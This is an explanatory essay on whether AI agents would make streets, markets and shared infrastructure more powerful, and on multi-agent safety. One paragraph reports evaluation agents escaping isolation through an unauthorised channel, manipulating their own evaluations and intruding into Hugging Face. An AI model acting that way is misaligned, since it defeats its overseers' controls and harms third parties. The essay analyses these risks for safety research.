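# Whether advanced AI would make markets, streets and other non-agentic systems far more powerful, and why this matters for safety

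## The claim and the terms it uses

Non-agentic systems are arrangements, such as streets and markets, that shape what people do without having goals or making choices of their own. Several AI safety researchers argue versions of the claim that advanced AI would make these systems much more powerful, because AI programs would use them in greater numbers and at higher speed than people can. On this view, the world could go badly even if each individual AI program were safe.

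A street is a small example. The length of its blocks, the width of its lanes and the timing of its lights affect where people walk, how fast drivers go and which shops get enough passing trade to survive. Bloom (2025), in *Agency, How to Lose It*, describes someone late for an appointment across a busy street, who can either hope for a gap in the traffic or walk to the end of a long block and press the button at the light. The street itself has no aims, but the people who shape it and its rules often do. Bloom traces the laws against jaywalking to a hard push by the car industry in the late 1920s.

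DeLong (2025) writes in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* that markets gather scattered knowledge about what people want and what is scarce, and turn it into prices that guide production and consumption. When the price of flour rises, some bakeries raise their prices, some change their recipes and some close, though nobody set out to close those particular bakeries.

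### Agents, systems and pressures

"Agent" here means something that chooses actions based on a goal and a picture of its surroundings. A person is an agent, and so is an AI system that someone has given a task. Other definitions are broader. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook definition, as von Csefalvay quotes it in *Between the motion and the act* (2025), requires only that an entity perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through actuators, so a thermostat would count. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. In OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an AI agent is an AI system that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. A program that plans and books a whole trip would qualify.

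The line between agents and systems is not sharp. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) counts corporations as group agents, whose motives may differ from those of their members, but describes traders in a financial market as individuals who interact within a system. On that reading, a company is an agent and the market where it sells is not. AI can fall on either side. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to think of large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making, and likens them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. In a tweet reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), Séb Krier similarly writes that AI is alien only in the way a stock market is. The argument about streets and markets is compatible with much of this, because it requires only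 that people give such models tasks and tools and let them act.

A system's pressure is the difference it makes to what its users gain or lose by acting one way rather than another. Suppose a walker needs three minutes to detour to the traffic light and one minute to wait for a gap in the traffic. Crossing mid-block saves two minutes, so the street's pressure favors crossing there. If traffic thickens until the wait is ten minutes, using the light saves seven minutes, and the pressure favors the light. The pressure often comes through other agents. In an example from *What, if not agency?*, a driver on the wrong side of the road first hears from the passengers, then from people honking, and eventually from the police. All of these are agents, but the pressure on the driver does not depend on any one of them.

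An externality is a cost or benefit of one user's action that falls on others instead of the user. Suppose a driver saves two minutes by cutting through a residential street, which makes a hundred people there each wait three seconds longer to cross. Together they lose five minutes. Their loss is the same even if the driver is careful and obeys the law.

Finally, an AI system is aligned if it pursues what its users or designers intend. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes moving alignment from the model to the whole system of interacting agents, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) write in *Full-Stack Alignment* of "co-aligning" AI and institutions. A market lacks alignment in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense it is aligned to the extent that its outcomes suit the people who live with them. Whether alignment is "enough" therefore depends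 partly on which sense a writer means.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the claim comes apart into steps that a reader can accept or reject one at a time.

1. A system without goals can have power over outcomes.
2. That power depends on how many agents use the system, how fast they act and how closely they respond to it.
3. AI would raise all three by a large factor, while human control over the system would not keep up.
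4. Making each agent safe does not make their combined effect safe.

Conclusion: safety work must also cover the systems through which agents affect one another.

"Power" here means how many decisions a system affects, how strongly it affects them, and how well the effect persists when individual users resist or leave. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for a relation between agents that social structures shape but only agents exercise. Readers who prefer that usage can replace "power" with "influence" in the list, and the remaining steps still follow.

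The effects of numbers, speed and responsiveness multiply, as an invented example shows. One shop charges more than its neighbour for the same goods. If a thousand shoppers compare prices once a week and one in ten switches, the more expensive shop loses 100 customers in a week. If ten thousand AI shopping agents compare prices every hour instead, and nine in ten switch, the shop loses 9,000 customers in an hour, even though the rules of the market are the same. A manager who reviews prices weekly could have coped with the human shoppers but would be far too late for the agents. Most shoppers would be glad to see overcharging punished so quickly, however. Stronger pressure is dangerous only where a system already pushes its users towards something harmful, or where the speed of the reaction itself does damage, and the four premises leave unstated the assumption that at least one of these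 conditions holds. Externalities are the usual reason to think that some systems push their users towards harm.

Tomašev and colleagues partly support the idea that the number of agents matters. They suggest that the collective intelligence of coordinated AI systems may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, as far as computing power allows. This conjecture is about what agents can do together, not the pressure a market puts on them. If deploying agents stays costly, they argue, the network of agents will stay sparse. If common technical standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, the network could grow faster than people build safeguards for it. How much AI raises a system's power therefore depends partly on economics, not just on how capable the models are.

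*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 that illustrates the worry about human control. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations and intended them to work in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it, divided up tasks and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to learn about the evaluation system. The evaluation itself can be seen as a non-agentic system, since it had no aims but gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked. The incident is weaker evidence that individually safe agents can form unsafe groups, because Törnberg's account does not establish that each agent would have behaved well alone.

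*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal result on that question. It counts a system of agents as unsafe if any of them ever requests a program from a set of dangerous ones. A property is "compositional" if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. The paper constructs two agents that are each safe on every input when they run alone but unsafe when they run together, so safety is not compositional. For example, one agent might only send a number, and the other might request a dangerous program only if it receives that number. The second agent is safe alone because no other agent is there to send it the number.

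Testing the two together would expose the problem. The paper shows that, in one setting, such a test always gives an answer but may take *N*<sup>*n*</sup> steps, where *n* is the number of agents. If *N* is 10, a test of two agents takes at most 100 steps, while a test of ten agents takes up to ten billion. The result proves that bad combinations exist, but it does not show how common they are among agents that people would actually build.

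Experiments give less clear evidence of how common misaligned collectives of aligned agents are. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports opinion dynamics across nine large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Each agent's tendency to conform to the others competed with a built-in bias towards certain positions. Conformity could drive populations of individually aligned agents into lasting misaligned states. What this finding shows depends on the definition of "aligned". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which itself argues that aligned agents can form misaligned collectives, concedes that the studies it cites use different notions of alignment. One of them, on opinion dynamics, counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position. None of the studies shows that its agents were perfectly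 aligned before they interacted.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) claims that how agents are connected, or their topology, matters more to safety than the alignment or size of the models. It compares a single agent that approves or declines a case with other arrangements, such as four agents that assess the same case and pass their outputs to a fifth, which decides. This claim is much stronger than the argument requires. The premise in the list is true if individual safety is not enough, even if it provides most of what is needed.

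Most of these studies concern agents that talk to one another or pass results along, while the claim about streets and markets concerns agents that may never communicate and meet only through a price or a queue. The mechanism can be similar. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes a population that produces a cascade of false belief even though no agent in it would spread misinformation independently. But we would need evidence from actual markets to know whether findings about conversation carry over to prices.

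If the premises hold, they support the fairly mild practical conclusion that safety work should cover how agents interact as well as how each one behaves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares this to traffic safety, where driver training targets the individual driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts govern how drivers interact. Few people would give up either. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want safeguards for groups of agents as well as for each agent. The main tool they propose is a carefully designed market, so they also see a means of control in the kind of system that the argument treats as a hazard.

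### Three strengths of the claim

People who accept the argument can mean different things by it. The mildest version is that non-agentic systems will matter more as AI agents start to use them. This version is neutral on whether the change is good or bad, so a faster and more accurate market would be evidence for it.

A more worrying version of the claim is that these systems could cause large harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes such harm as systemic risk, which arises from how AI systems interact with one another and with markets and other social structures, even when each AI system works as designed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the electricity grid as its main case. Many agents could soon respond in real time to a fluctuating electricity price, as high-frequency traders do in financial markets, but a failure on the grid can cause widespread blackouts.

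Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a fictional chain of this kind. A minor bug disables a major internet provider, and companies' agents automatically start servers at rival cloud firms. The rivals' agents treat the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Connected self-driving cars pull over and trap ambulances. The scenario is fictional, so it doesn't show how likely such a chain is, but it illustrates how large harm could occur without any agent departing from its instructions.

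In that story people shut all the markets temporarily, and some order returns. In the strongest version of the claim, humans would one day lose control permanently because the automated systems would be too entrenched, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to switch off. This version requires a further premise about irreversibility, and some people who take AI risk seriously doubt it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* distinguishes the risk that an AI system pursues goals its operators do not share from structural risks, such as arms races, and from accidents in complex systems. It finds that misaligned goals provide the clearest cases of existential catastrophe. A reader could agree with that and still expect markets full of AI agents to do serious damage.

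### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part is the theory of externalities, which economists developed long before anyone applied it to AI. One lasting dispute in the theory is whether a central authority should set rules for externalities or the parties should bargain over them. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, whose title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, applies this dispute to AI and argues that societies fell back on planners because bargaining cost too much.

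In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote of an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Andrew Critch collected this and related ideas in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. These processes lead to much the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. A 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment described a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation.

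Research on large populations of AI agents grew during the same period. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorted failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and listed seven risk factors, including network effects and selection pressures. Tomašev and colleagues published related work in December 2025. Törnberg's 2026 paper proposes experiments that place matched populations of agents under different institutional rules to isolate the effects of those rules.

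The pairing of streets with markets has no obvious original source. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) comes close when it lists navigation algorithms that redirect millions of vehicles alongside algorithmic markets that influence financial flows. But it treats AI as an actor with its own power, and roads and markets as places where AI exercises that power.

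## Whether a system without goals can have power

The first premise of the argument is that a system without goals can have power over outcomes. Some people reject it because they think only agents have power. Others grant that markets are powerful but think anything so powerful must in effect be pursuing a goal. Both replies depend on what makes something an agent, which philosophers and AI researchers disagree about.

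### Three accounts of agency

On the strictest account, an agent has goals and beliefs of its own. The philosopher John Searle tied these to "intentionality", an individual's capacity to direct mental states at things in the world. Timaite and Castelle note in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that he gave this capacity a biological origin. A thermostat has a temperature setting but no concept of a room, so it is not an agent on this account, and neither is a street or a market. Every trader in a market wants something, but the market has no goal of its own. A company is harder to classify, because it has a written strategy and sales forecasts that its staff consult before they act. If beliefs require a brain, only the staff have them, but a reader willing to count the documents as goals and beliefs could call the company an agent.

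Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, asked how best to predict a thing's behaviour. An engineer could work out when an alarm clock will ring from its gears and springs, but most people assume it will ring at the time its owner set, because its maker designed it to. With people, we usually work out what they probably believe and want, given their situation, and expect them to act on it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. If it reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, he counts the thing as a believer in the fullest sense.

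The stance works on many kinds of things. Dennett applies it to thermostats, which turn off the boiler once they "believe" the room is warm enough, and to apple trees, because some varieties are more "cautious" than others about concluding that spring has come. He even includes lightning, which an electrician told him can sometimes be tricked into taking a second-best path to the ground. Because the stance applies so widely, a yes-or-no answer about whether something is an agent is not very informative. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that we stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one.

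It makes almost no sense to treat a street as having goals. Anyone who knows the length of the block and the timing of the lights can predict where people will cross, and adding that the street "wants" them to cross there doesn't improve the prediction. Treating a company as having goals often makes a lot of sense. An outsider who knows nothing about an airline's pricing department can predict that the airline will probably match a rival's fare cut because it "wants" to keep its share of the route. A market falls in between. If a government caps rents, someone who imagines that the market "wants" to charge more will rightly expect landlords to ask for payments on the side. But ordinary supply and demand predicts the same thing, and gives some idea of how large the payments will be.

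The test in a third account is whether a thing keeps bringing about the same outcome when something disturbs it, regardless of whether it has a mind. A thermostat passes because it runs the boiler for longer if someone opens a window. A company passes because it looks for another supplier if it loses one. A street fails because, when roadworks close a lane, drivers find another route but the street itself does nothing.

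The market is again hard to classify. Suppose a frost destroys half of an orange crop. The price rises, some shoppers buy apples instead, and growers elsewhere pick more fruit, until supply and demand are back in balance at a new price that nobody chose. It is unclear whether the market steered towards that balance or whether "balance" is just our name for the place where trading settles, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

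| Account | Thermostat | Street | Market | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own goals and beliefs | No | No | No | Only if its documents count |
| Easier to predict if we assume it has goals | Yes, in a small way | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| Steers towards an outcome despite disturbance | Yes, within the boiler's capacity | No | Towards a balance, not a fixed price | Yes, until it fails |

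The essay *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?* examines the market in detail. Its title refers to Adam Smith's image for how self-interested traders can produce a result none of them intended. The essay's main evidence is that trade tends to survive attempts to suppress it. When a price is capped, queues and side payments partly replace it in determining who gets the goods. Banned trade moves to informal markets and willing intermediaries. When a currency collapses, people keep trading in goods, foreign money or favours.

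The essay proposes four tests that do not mention minds at all:

- Does the thing persist and adapt as its environment changes?
- Do past interactions influence its behaviour in ways that no single participant accounts for?
- Do different interventions produce different, structured responses?
- Does the pattern recover after a disruption?

Markets do well on all four tests. For example, inventories, contracts and balance sheets carry forward the effects of past trades, which is the kind of memory that counts for the second test.

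But these tests may be too easy, because a river would also do well on them. It shifts its course over the years, its bed holds traces of past floods, a dam affects it differently from a drained marsh, and it often cuts a new channel when something blocks the old one. The examples of suppressed trade are general patterns rather than documented episodes, so they cannot show how often trade fails to recover. The author, who discloses using ChatGPT to help with the writing, has no confident answer to the question in the title. One commenter on the essay thinks the market is just a way of adding up what individuals do, and that the sum is somewhat predictable because people resemble one another.

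### The dispute over markets

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, approached the question through decision theory. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and a system maximises it if its choices always lead to the highest score available. According to several theorems, roughly, a system that doesn't behave like this wastes resources. For example, someone might pay a dollar to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum and a third to swap the plum for the apple. They would end up with the same apple and three dollars less. Traders quickly exploit such mistakes, so financial markets contain few of them. One might therefore expect a market to have a utility function, and so a goal of sorts.

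Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that a market generally does not have a single set of preferences, because what it does depends on who holds the wealth. Suppose Ana always keeps three quarters of her money in shares and the rest in bonds, while Ben keeps one quarter in shares. Together they have $100. If Ana has $80 of it, the two hold $65 in shares. If Ben has the $80, they hold $35 in shares, even if prices are the same. An observer who sees only the prices and the total wealth cannot tell which portfolio the market "prefers", because that depends on whether Ana or Ben did better in the past.

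Wentworth compared a market to a committee in which every member has a veto. The committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that leaves it worse off than before. But if one member prefers A and another prefers B, the committee keeps whichever it already has, so it has no single ranking of outcomes.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, replied that capable traders would not accept this arrangement, because the vetoes leave them worse off. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Subagents*, reports that Soares convinced him, and gives an example. John and David share a pizza that starts as plain cheese. They receive a few random offers to change the topping, and either can refuse. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. From best to worst, John ranks the other toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy,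 pepperoni, mushroom. If mushroom comes first and anchovy second, John refuses the anchovy. If anchovy comes first and pepperoni second, David refuses the pepperoni. So they sometimes end up with mushroom and never move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom.

John and David can do better with a contract made before any offers arrive. John agrees to give up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David does the same for his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the two probabilities correctly, they eat anchovy exactly as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, so both gain on average. Wentworth argues more generally that members of a group who can contract freely will keep making such deals until the group behaves like a single utility maximiser. This assumes that the members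 can agree on how to divide the gains, and the basic version of the result also assumes that they expect the same offers.

Wentworth then used the result to challenge economists, most of whom deny that a real market behaves like one "representative agent". If they are right, nobody has arranged certain deals that would benefit everyone, and he asked why economists have not become rich by arranging them. The likely reason is that contracts among millions of strangers are expensive to write and enforce. Wentworth partly anticipated this, since he expected most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people can see, and marketing them.

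Elliott Thornley objected in the comments, and the thread did not settle the matter. His own proposal for keeping AI systems willing to shut down relies on gaps in their preferences. He argued that a group can avoid the waste without resolving its disagreements. It only has to reject any series of trades if another available series would be at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It can choose arbitrarily among the rest. Wentworth answered that a group rarely knows in advance which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied that it can estimate the chances, and that a group that never learns of a missed opportunity has no reason to change its preferences because of it.

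Wentworth's first position seems to describe today's markets better. People trade with strangers, hold different beliefs and leave many mutually beneficial deals unmade. Soares's argument is more useful for predicting what would happen if bargaining took almost no time, effort or money. That could matter if AI agents negotiate for people this easily, because markets would then act more like single agents than they do today.

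### What a system's power consists of

We can describe how a system affects people's choices without first deciding whether it is an agent. Under the earlier definition, a system's power depends on how many decisions it affects, how strongly it affects them, and how much the effect persists when users change. None of these requires the system to have a goal. We can measure the strength of the effect by how much a user loses by acting against the system. This three-part division is our own, and we use it to make a street and a market comparable.

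Suppose 10,000 people a day want to cross a street with a very long block, where crossing mid-block saves two minutes, as in the earlier example. The street influences many decisions, but its pressure is only moderately hard to resist, since a cautious person can spend an extra two minutes a day for life. If half the residents move away and others take their place, roughly the same share of people will cross mid-block, because the block is still just as long. The street is also passive, in that its layout stays the same no matter how many people cross at the light.

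A market affects people differently, because its prices change with what they do. Suppose a town buys 1,000 boxes of eggs a week at $3 each. For every 10 cents the price falls, shoppers want 20 more boxes and farmers offer 20 fewer. Then shoppers who buy 100 boxes a week start a boycott. At the old price 100 boxes would go unsold, so the price drops to $2.75, where the other shoppers buy 950 boxes and the farmers supply 950. The boycott of 100 boxes has cut sales by only 50, because other people buy more at the lower price. If 100 walkers in the other example decide to use the light, that doesn't lead 50 others to start crossing mid-block.

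Resisting a market can also have much worse consequences than resisting a street, which only makes a person arrive a little later. Take a bakery that breaks even on 1,000 loaves a week. If the flour for each loaf becomes 20 cents more expensive and the owner refuses to change prices or recipes, the bakery loses $200 a week. With $5,000 in savings, it can stay open for 25 weeks. After that it closes, and its customers go to bakeries that did adjust. *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?* describes this as selection among behaviours rather than a choice of particular actors. This selection makes the effect of the flour price very persistent, because people who resist it tend to leave the market.

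AI programs are one kind of replacement user. *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* (2026) describes a household whose AI agent buys electricity and decides overnight when to charge the car, within comfort limits the family has set. The price of electricity still affects these decisions, probably more than when the family made them, because a program can respond to a price change while its owners are asleep.

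A system can have a great deal of power over its users even if whoever sets its rules can easily change it. If the city adds a crossing in the middle of the long block, it changes 10,000 decisions a day at once, and nothing about the street prevents this. Markets are harder to change, as the price caps show, but governments often change them. A system can therefore be powerful in this sense without being out of control.

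### Whether only people act

A critic can accept these examples and still say that "power" is a metaphor, because streets and markets don't do anything. On this view, people cross roads and sell eggs, and an honest account would name those people. Metaphors about markets deserve particular caution. In *In Search of the Invisible Hand*, Cass (2025) points out that Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" only once in *The Wealth of Nations* and once in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Cass argues that later writers turned a remark about specific conditions into blind faith in markets.

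Someone who objects only to the word "power" can say "influence" instead. The more serious objection is that once we have described what each person did and why, the structure explains nothing further. This conflicts with Andrew Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, which leads to much the same outcome whoever carries out its steps. T. K. Gilbert, posting as tkgilbert, says a process is agent-agnostic if roles, such as producer and consumer, explain its major decisions better than the identities of the particular agents do. To understand how a market of this kind might fail, he would look less at what one firm may do than at whether the market has monopolies or unions and whether its regulators are likely to end up serving the industry.

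We can apply Gilbert's idea by imagining different people in the same roles and asking whether the outcome would change. When flour becomes more expensive, an owner's plan to retire may explain why one bakery closed and its neighbour did not. But if the town's ten bakeries had ten other owners, the higher price would probably still close a few of them, so the owners' circumstances only explain which ones closed. Likewise, a list of the people queuing outside a shop after a price cap would not explain why there was a queue.

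A review of *Abstract Market Theory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes three ways a large group can reach a common valuation: deliberation, voting under agreed rules, and decentralised, anonymous processes such as markets. After a debate or a committee vote, we can usually say who argued for the result and who supported it. But the price of lettuce comes from thousands of purchases, and for most of them it doesn't matter who the buyer was.

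Dennett made a related point about individual people. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, he writes that the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires persist strongly despite physical variations that might as well be random. If you know that a friend intends to come to dinner, you can predict her arrival without knowing which route she will take. A description of every movement of her body would be more detailed but would make the pattern harder to see. The same reasoning seems to apply to markets, where we can predict that a higher price will reduce sales without knowing which shoppers will stop buying. Anyone who rejects the explanation of sales because only individuals act would need to explain why the one about the friend is acceptable, given that only cells and molecules move.

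The objection is right about some cases, however. If one company buys nearly all the milk in a region, knowing which company it is and what its managers plan explains a lot about the price. People also write the rules. Gilbert himself expects the most likely failures among many powerful actors to be particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. So whether a structure or a person explains more depends on the market and on the question. For example, the length of the block explains where people cross this year, but explaining why the block is so long requires looking at the planners' decisions.

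Saying that "the market" raised the rent may also suggest that nobody has to answer for it. Bruno Latour, a sociologist, treated anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer or a basket, and by that standard a street is an actor too. Timaite and Castelle think that his approach fails to address power and accountability, and cite Monica Casper's argument that crediting non-humans with agency can deflect responsibility from people. They have AI companies in mind, but landlords could use the same excuse. The premise that systems without goals can have power does not require crediting them with agency. We can say that the housing market puts strong pressure on rents and still hold landlords responsible for what they charge, and legislators for the rules.

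### Whether powerful systems are agents after all

The opposite objection is that a powerful system without goals cannot last. A process that is very good at finding and using every gain will behave as though it had a goal, whatever it consists of. Soares's argument gives one reason to believe this, since traders who keep making deals that benefit all of them would turn their market into a utility maximiser. On this view, systems that are not agents are weak or wasteful.

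If that were true, the premise would be wrong as worded, at least for the strongest markets. The conclusion that safety work must cover more than individual AI programs would still hold, because the market would be another agent to worry about. But the work would change, because researchers would have to ask what the market as a whole was pursuing and whether it would resist correction, much as they now do with AI systems. They could also try to align it in the narrow sense of the word, which applies only to things with goals.

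Present markets seem to fall well short of this. Traders look ahead, so a price cap announced for next month may lead them to hoard goods today. But each trader hoards for private reasons, and there is no joint plan to defeat the cap unless some of them make one. A company that dislikes a proposed law can decide on a strategy, hire lobbyists and keep the plan secret. A market can do this only through a body such as a trade association, which is an agent in the ordinary sense. A regulator who faces only the market therefore has no opponent, though the traders' separate reactions may be strong.

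Externalities are further evidence that markets are not single maximisers. In the earlier example, a driver saves two minutes by cutting through a residential street, and the residents lose five minutes in total. If everyone values a minute equally, the residents could pay the driver the equivalent of three minutes to stay on the main road, and everyone would be better off. They don't, because organising a hundred people and finding the driver would take far more than five minutes. This is the same kind of missed deal as the pepperoni pizza. Much of the harm people worry about from non-agentic systems exists because nobody has made such deals.

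Easy bargaining between AI agents would therefore make markets more like agents and remove some of the externalities that make them harmful. But a market that became a single maximiser this way would give weight only to the interests of those who took part in the bargaining, probably in proportion to what they could offer. It would give no weight to people who had nothing to trade or were not yet born.

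## Streets, networks and other shared infrastructure

Roads and computer networks allow a fairly direct test of the second premise, that a system's power depends on the number, speed and responsiveness of its users. Both have limited capacity, and engineers have long measured congestion, the delay or loss of quality that users cause one another. AI programs already use both, so the theory can be compared with some evidence.

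### How delay grows near the limit

The simplest model is a single queue. A server can answer 100 requests a second on average, and requests arrive at random. The mean time between a request and its answer, in seconds, is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

This gives a wait of about 0.011 seconds at 10 arrivals a second, 0.02 seconds at 50, 0.1 seconds at 90 and 1 second at 99. The wait grows tenfold between 90 and 99 arrivals a second.

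A new user also slows the others, which is an externality. The total time that all users spend in the system, for each second that passes, is arrivals multiplied by the mean time, or arrivals / (capacity − arrivals). One more arrival a second raises this total by capacity / (capacity − arrivals)². With a capacity of 100 a second and 90 already arriving, the increase is 1 second. The new user's own time in the system accounts for 0.1 second of this, and the other 0.9 is added delay for everyone else.

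| Arrivals a second | Mean time for each request | Delay a further request imposes on others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 seconds |

The formula holds if the server handles requests one at a time in order of arrival, the line can grow to any length, nobody gives up, and arrivals stay below capacity long enough for the queue to settle. Requests must also arrive independently, and processing times must follow a particular distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. Real services break most of these conditions. For example, they run many machines, and impatient people leave, which shortens the queue. But delay still rises steeply near capacity in most realistic models.

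Software agents can push a shared service to its limit even if the number of users stays the same. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second, and 90 people each send one a second. If ten of them switch to agents that send two, arrivals reach 100 a second and the queue tends to grow without limit. Agents may also send requests in bursts, because many programs run on the hour or react to the same event. If 50 requests arrive together at the start of each second, the average one takes about 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.02 if the same number arrive at random times.

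In theory, the standard remedy is a toll. *Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue under various constraints* (2023) describes a pricing policy in which each customer who joins a queue pays the expected loss they cause the others. At 90 arrivals a second, the toll would be the value of 0.9 seconds of other people's time.

### Why sensible route choices can add up badly

Drivers choose between routes as well as whether to travel. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 minutes if all 1,000 use it and proportionally less if fewer do. Since the second road is never slower than the first, everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half took the first road instead, 500 people would spend 60 minutes and 500 would spend 30, for an average of 45.

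According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to notice this problem, in 1920. Researchers call it selfish routing when each driver takes their own fastest route. They measure the loss by the price of anarchy, which is the average travel time under selfish routing divided by the lowest possible average. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3.

The mathematician Dietrich Braess found a stranger case in 1968. Two routes lead from a suburb to a city, each made up of two roads. One road always takes 30 minutes, and the other takes 30 minutes if all drivers use it and proportionally less otherwise. The two routes have these roads in opposite order. If drivers split evenly between the routes, each trip takes 45 minutes, with 30 on one road and 15 on the other.

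Now the city builds a very fast shortcut between the midpoints of the two routes, so that a driver can take both of the roads that slow down with traffic and avoid the two that always take the same time. The first driver to do so needs only 30 minutes. But once everyone does it, both roads are full and the trip takes 60 minutes. Nobody can do better by going back to an old route, which would also take 60 minutes. The shortcut has made every driver's trip 15 minutes longer, and closing it would help all of them.

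The ratio is at most 4/3 when travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, but real roads often slow down more suddenly as they fill. In Pigou's example, if the second road's time rose with the tenth power of its share of the drivers, selfish routing would still take 60 minutes, while a planner who sent about 21% of drivers down the first road could cut the average to about 17 minutes. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) shows that the ratio can grow without limit as travel time rises more steeply with traffic.

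Adding users does not always increase this loss. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) analyzes Pigou's network as traffic grows. With up to 500 drivers, selfish routing loses nothing, because the second road is the best choice for everyone. The ratio of selfish to best possible travel time peaks at 1,000 drivers and then falls. With 2,000 drivers, selfish routing takes 60 minutes and the best possible average is still 52.5, because even the best routing sends most people down the slow road. In real cities the loss may be moderate. *When is selfish routing bad?* reports an estimate for Singapore that puts the ratio's upper bound between 1.11 and 1.22.

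These models assume that drivers know which route is fastest, so better information can cause the harm. Suppose half of Pigou's drivers take the first road out of habit, and the average trip takes 45 minutes. Then they all install an app that shows the second road takes only 30. The first few who switch save almost half an hour. Once all 500 have switched, their trip takes 60 minutes, as before, and the other 500 drivers have each lost half an hour.

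### Navigation apps

Routing apps let researchers study what happens when drivers respond more closely to a road network. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) modelled a freeway in Pasadena, California, and the main city roads parallel to it. When no driver used an app, most stayed on the freeway even though the city roads were faster. As more drivers used apps, traffic moved onto the city roads, and all routes took equally long once about 17% of drivers used an app.

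If the model is right, a minority of well-informed drivers was enough to use up every gain from switching routes, so a better navigation system would add little, at least on that stretch of road. This counts against the idea that AI must greatly strengthen the pressure of every system it touches. The change also affected residents along the city roads who never used an app, because they got traffic that used to stay on the freeway.

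In a larger simulation, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) used location data from real trips to reproduce traffic in three cities, and varied how many drivers followed routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox or TomTom. In every city and with every service, the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads as the number of users rose. But when traffic was light, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. As in the queue, the damage therefore depends on how full the roads are.

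*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes a more serious failure, in which drivers who follow live advice can fill the recommended route until the remaining traffic gets stuck at the entrance to the network. Most models of selfish routing assume that congestion only slows traffic, but this one limits how much traffic roads can accept. All three results come from models, so they are better evidence of how route advice can cause harm than of how often it has.

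### Cars that travel empty

Driverless cars could add traffic as well as redirect it. Harb, Walker and Malik (2021) tested this in *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility*. They gave 43 households around Sacramento a private chauffeur for one or two weeks to simulate having a driverless car. The chauffeur could run errands alone, or take the car home to avoid a parking fee. They tracked each household's travel before, during and after this period.

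The households' vehicle miles rose by 60%, and trips with only the chauffeur in the car made up more than half of the increase. The number of trips rose by 25%, and 85% of the additional trips had no passengers, according to the full report, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, 2022). Travel by public transport fell more than travel by any other mode. An earlier pilot with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles*, also found sizable increases in trips and mileage.

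Some of the extra travel was clearly good for people. Retired households increased their mileage by 121%, and older and disabled participants found it easier to go out at night or travel far. The 60% may not carry over to a whole city, because a chauffeur for a week is a novelty and 43 households are too few to slow the roads they use. If everyone had such a car, congestion would discourage some trips. Still, the experiment is better evidence than a survey of what people expect to do, because it measured what they did when a car could travel alone.

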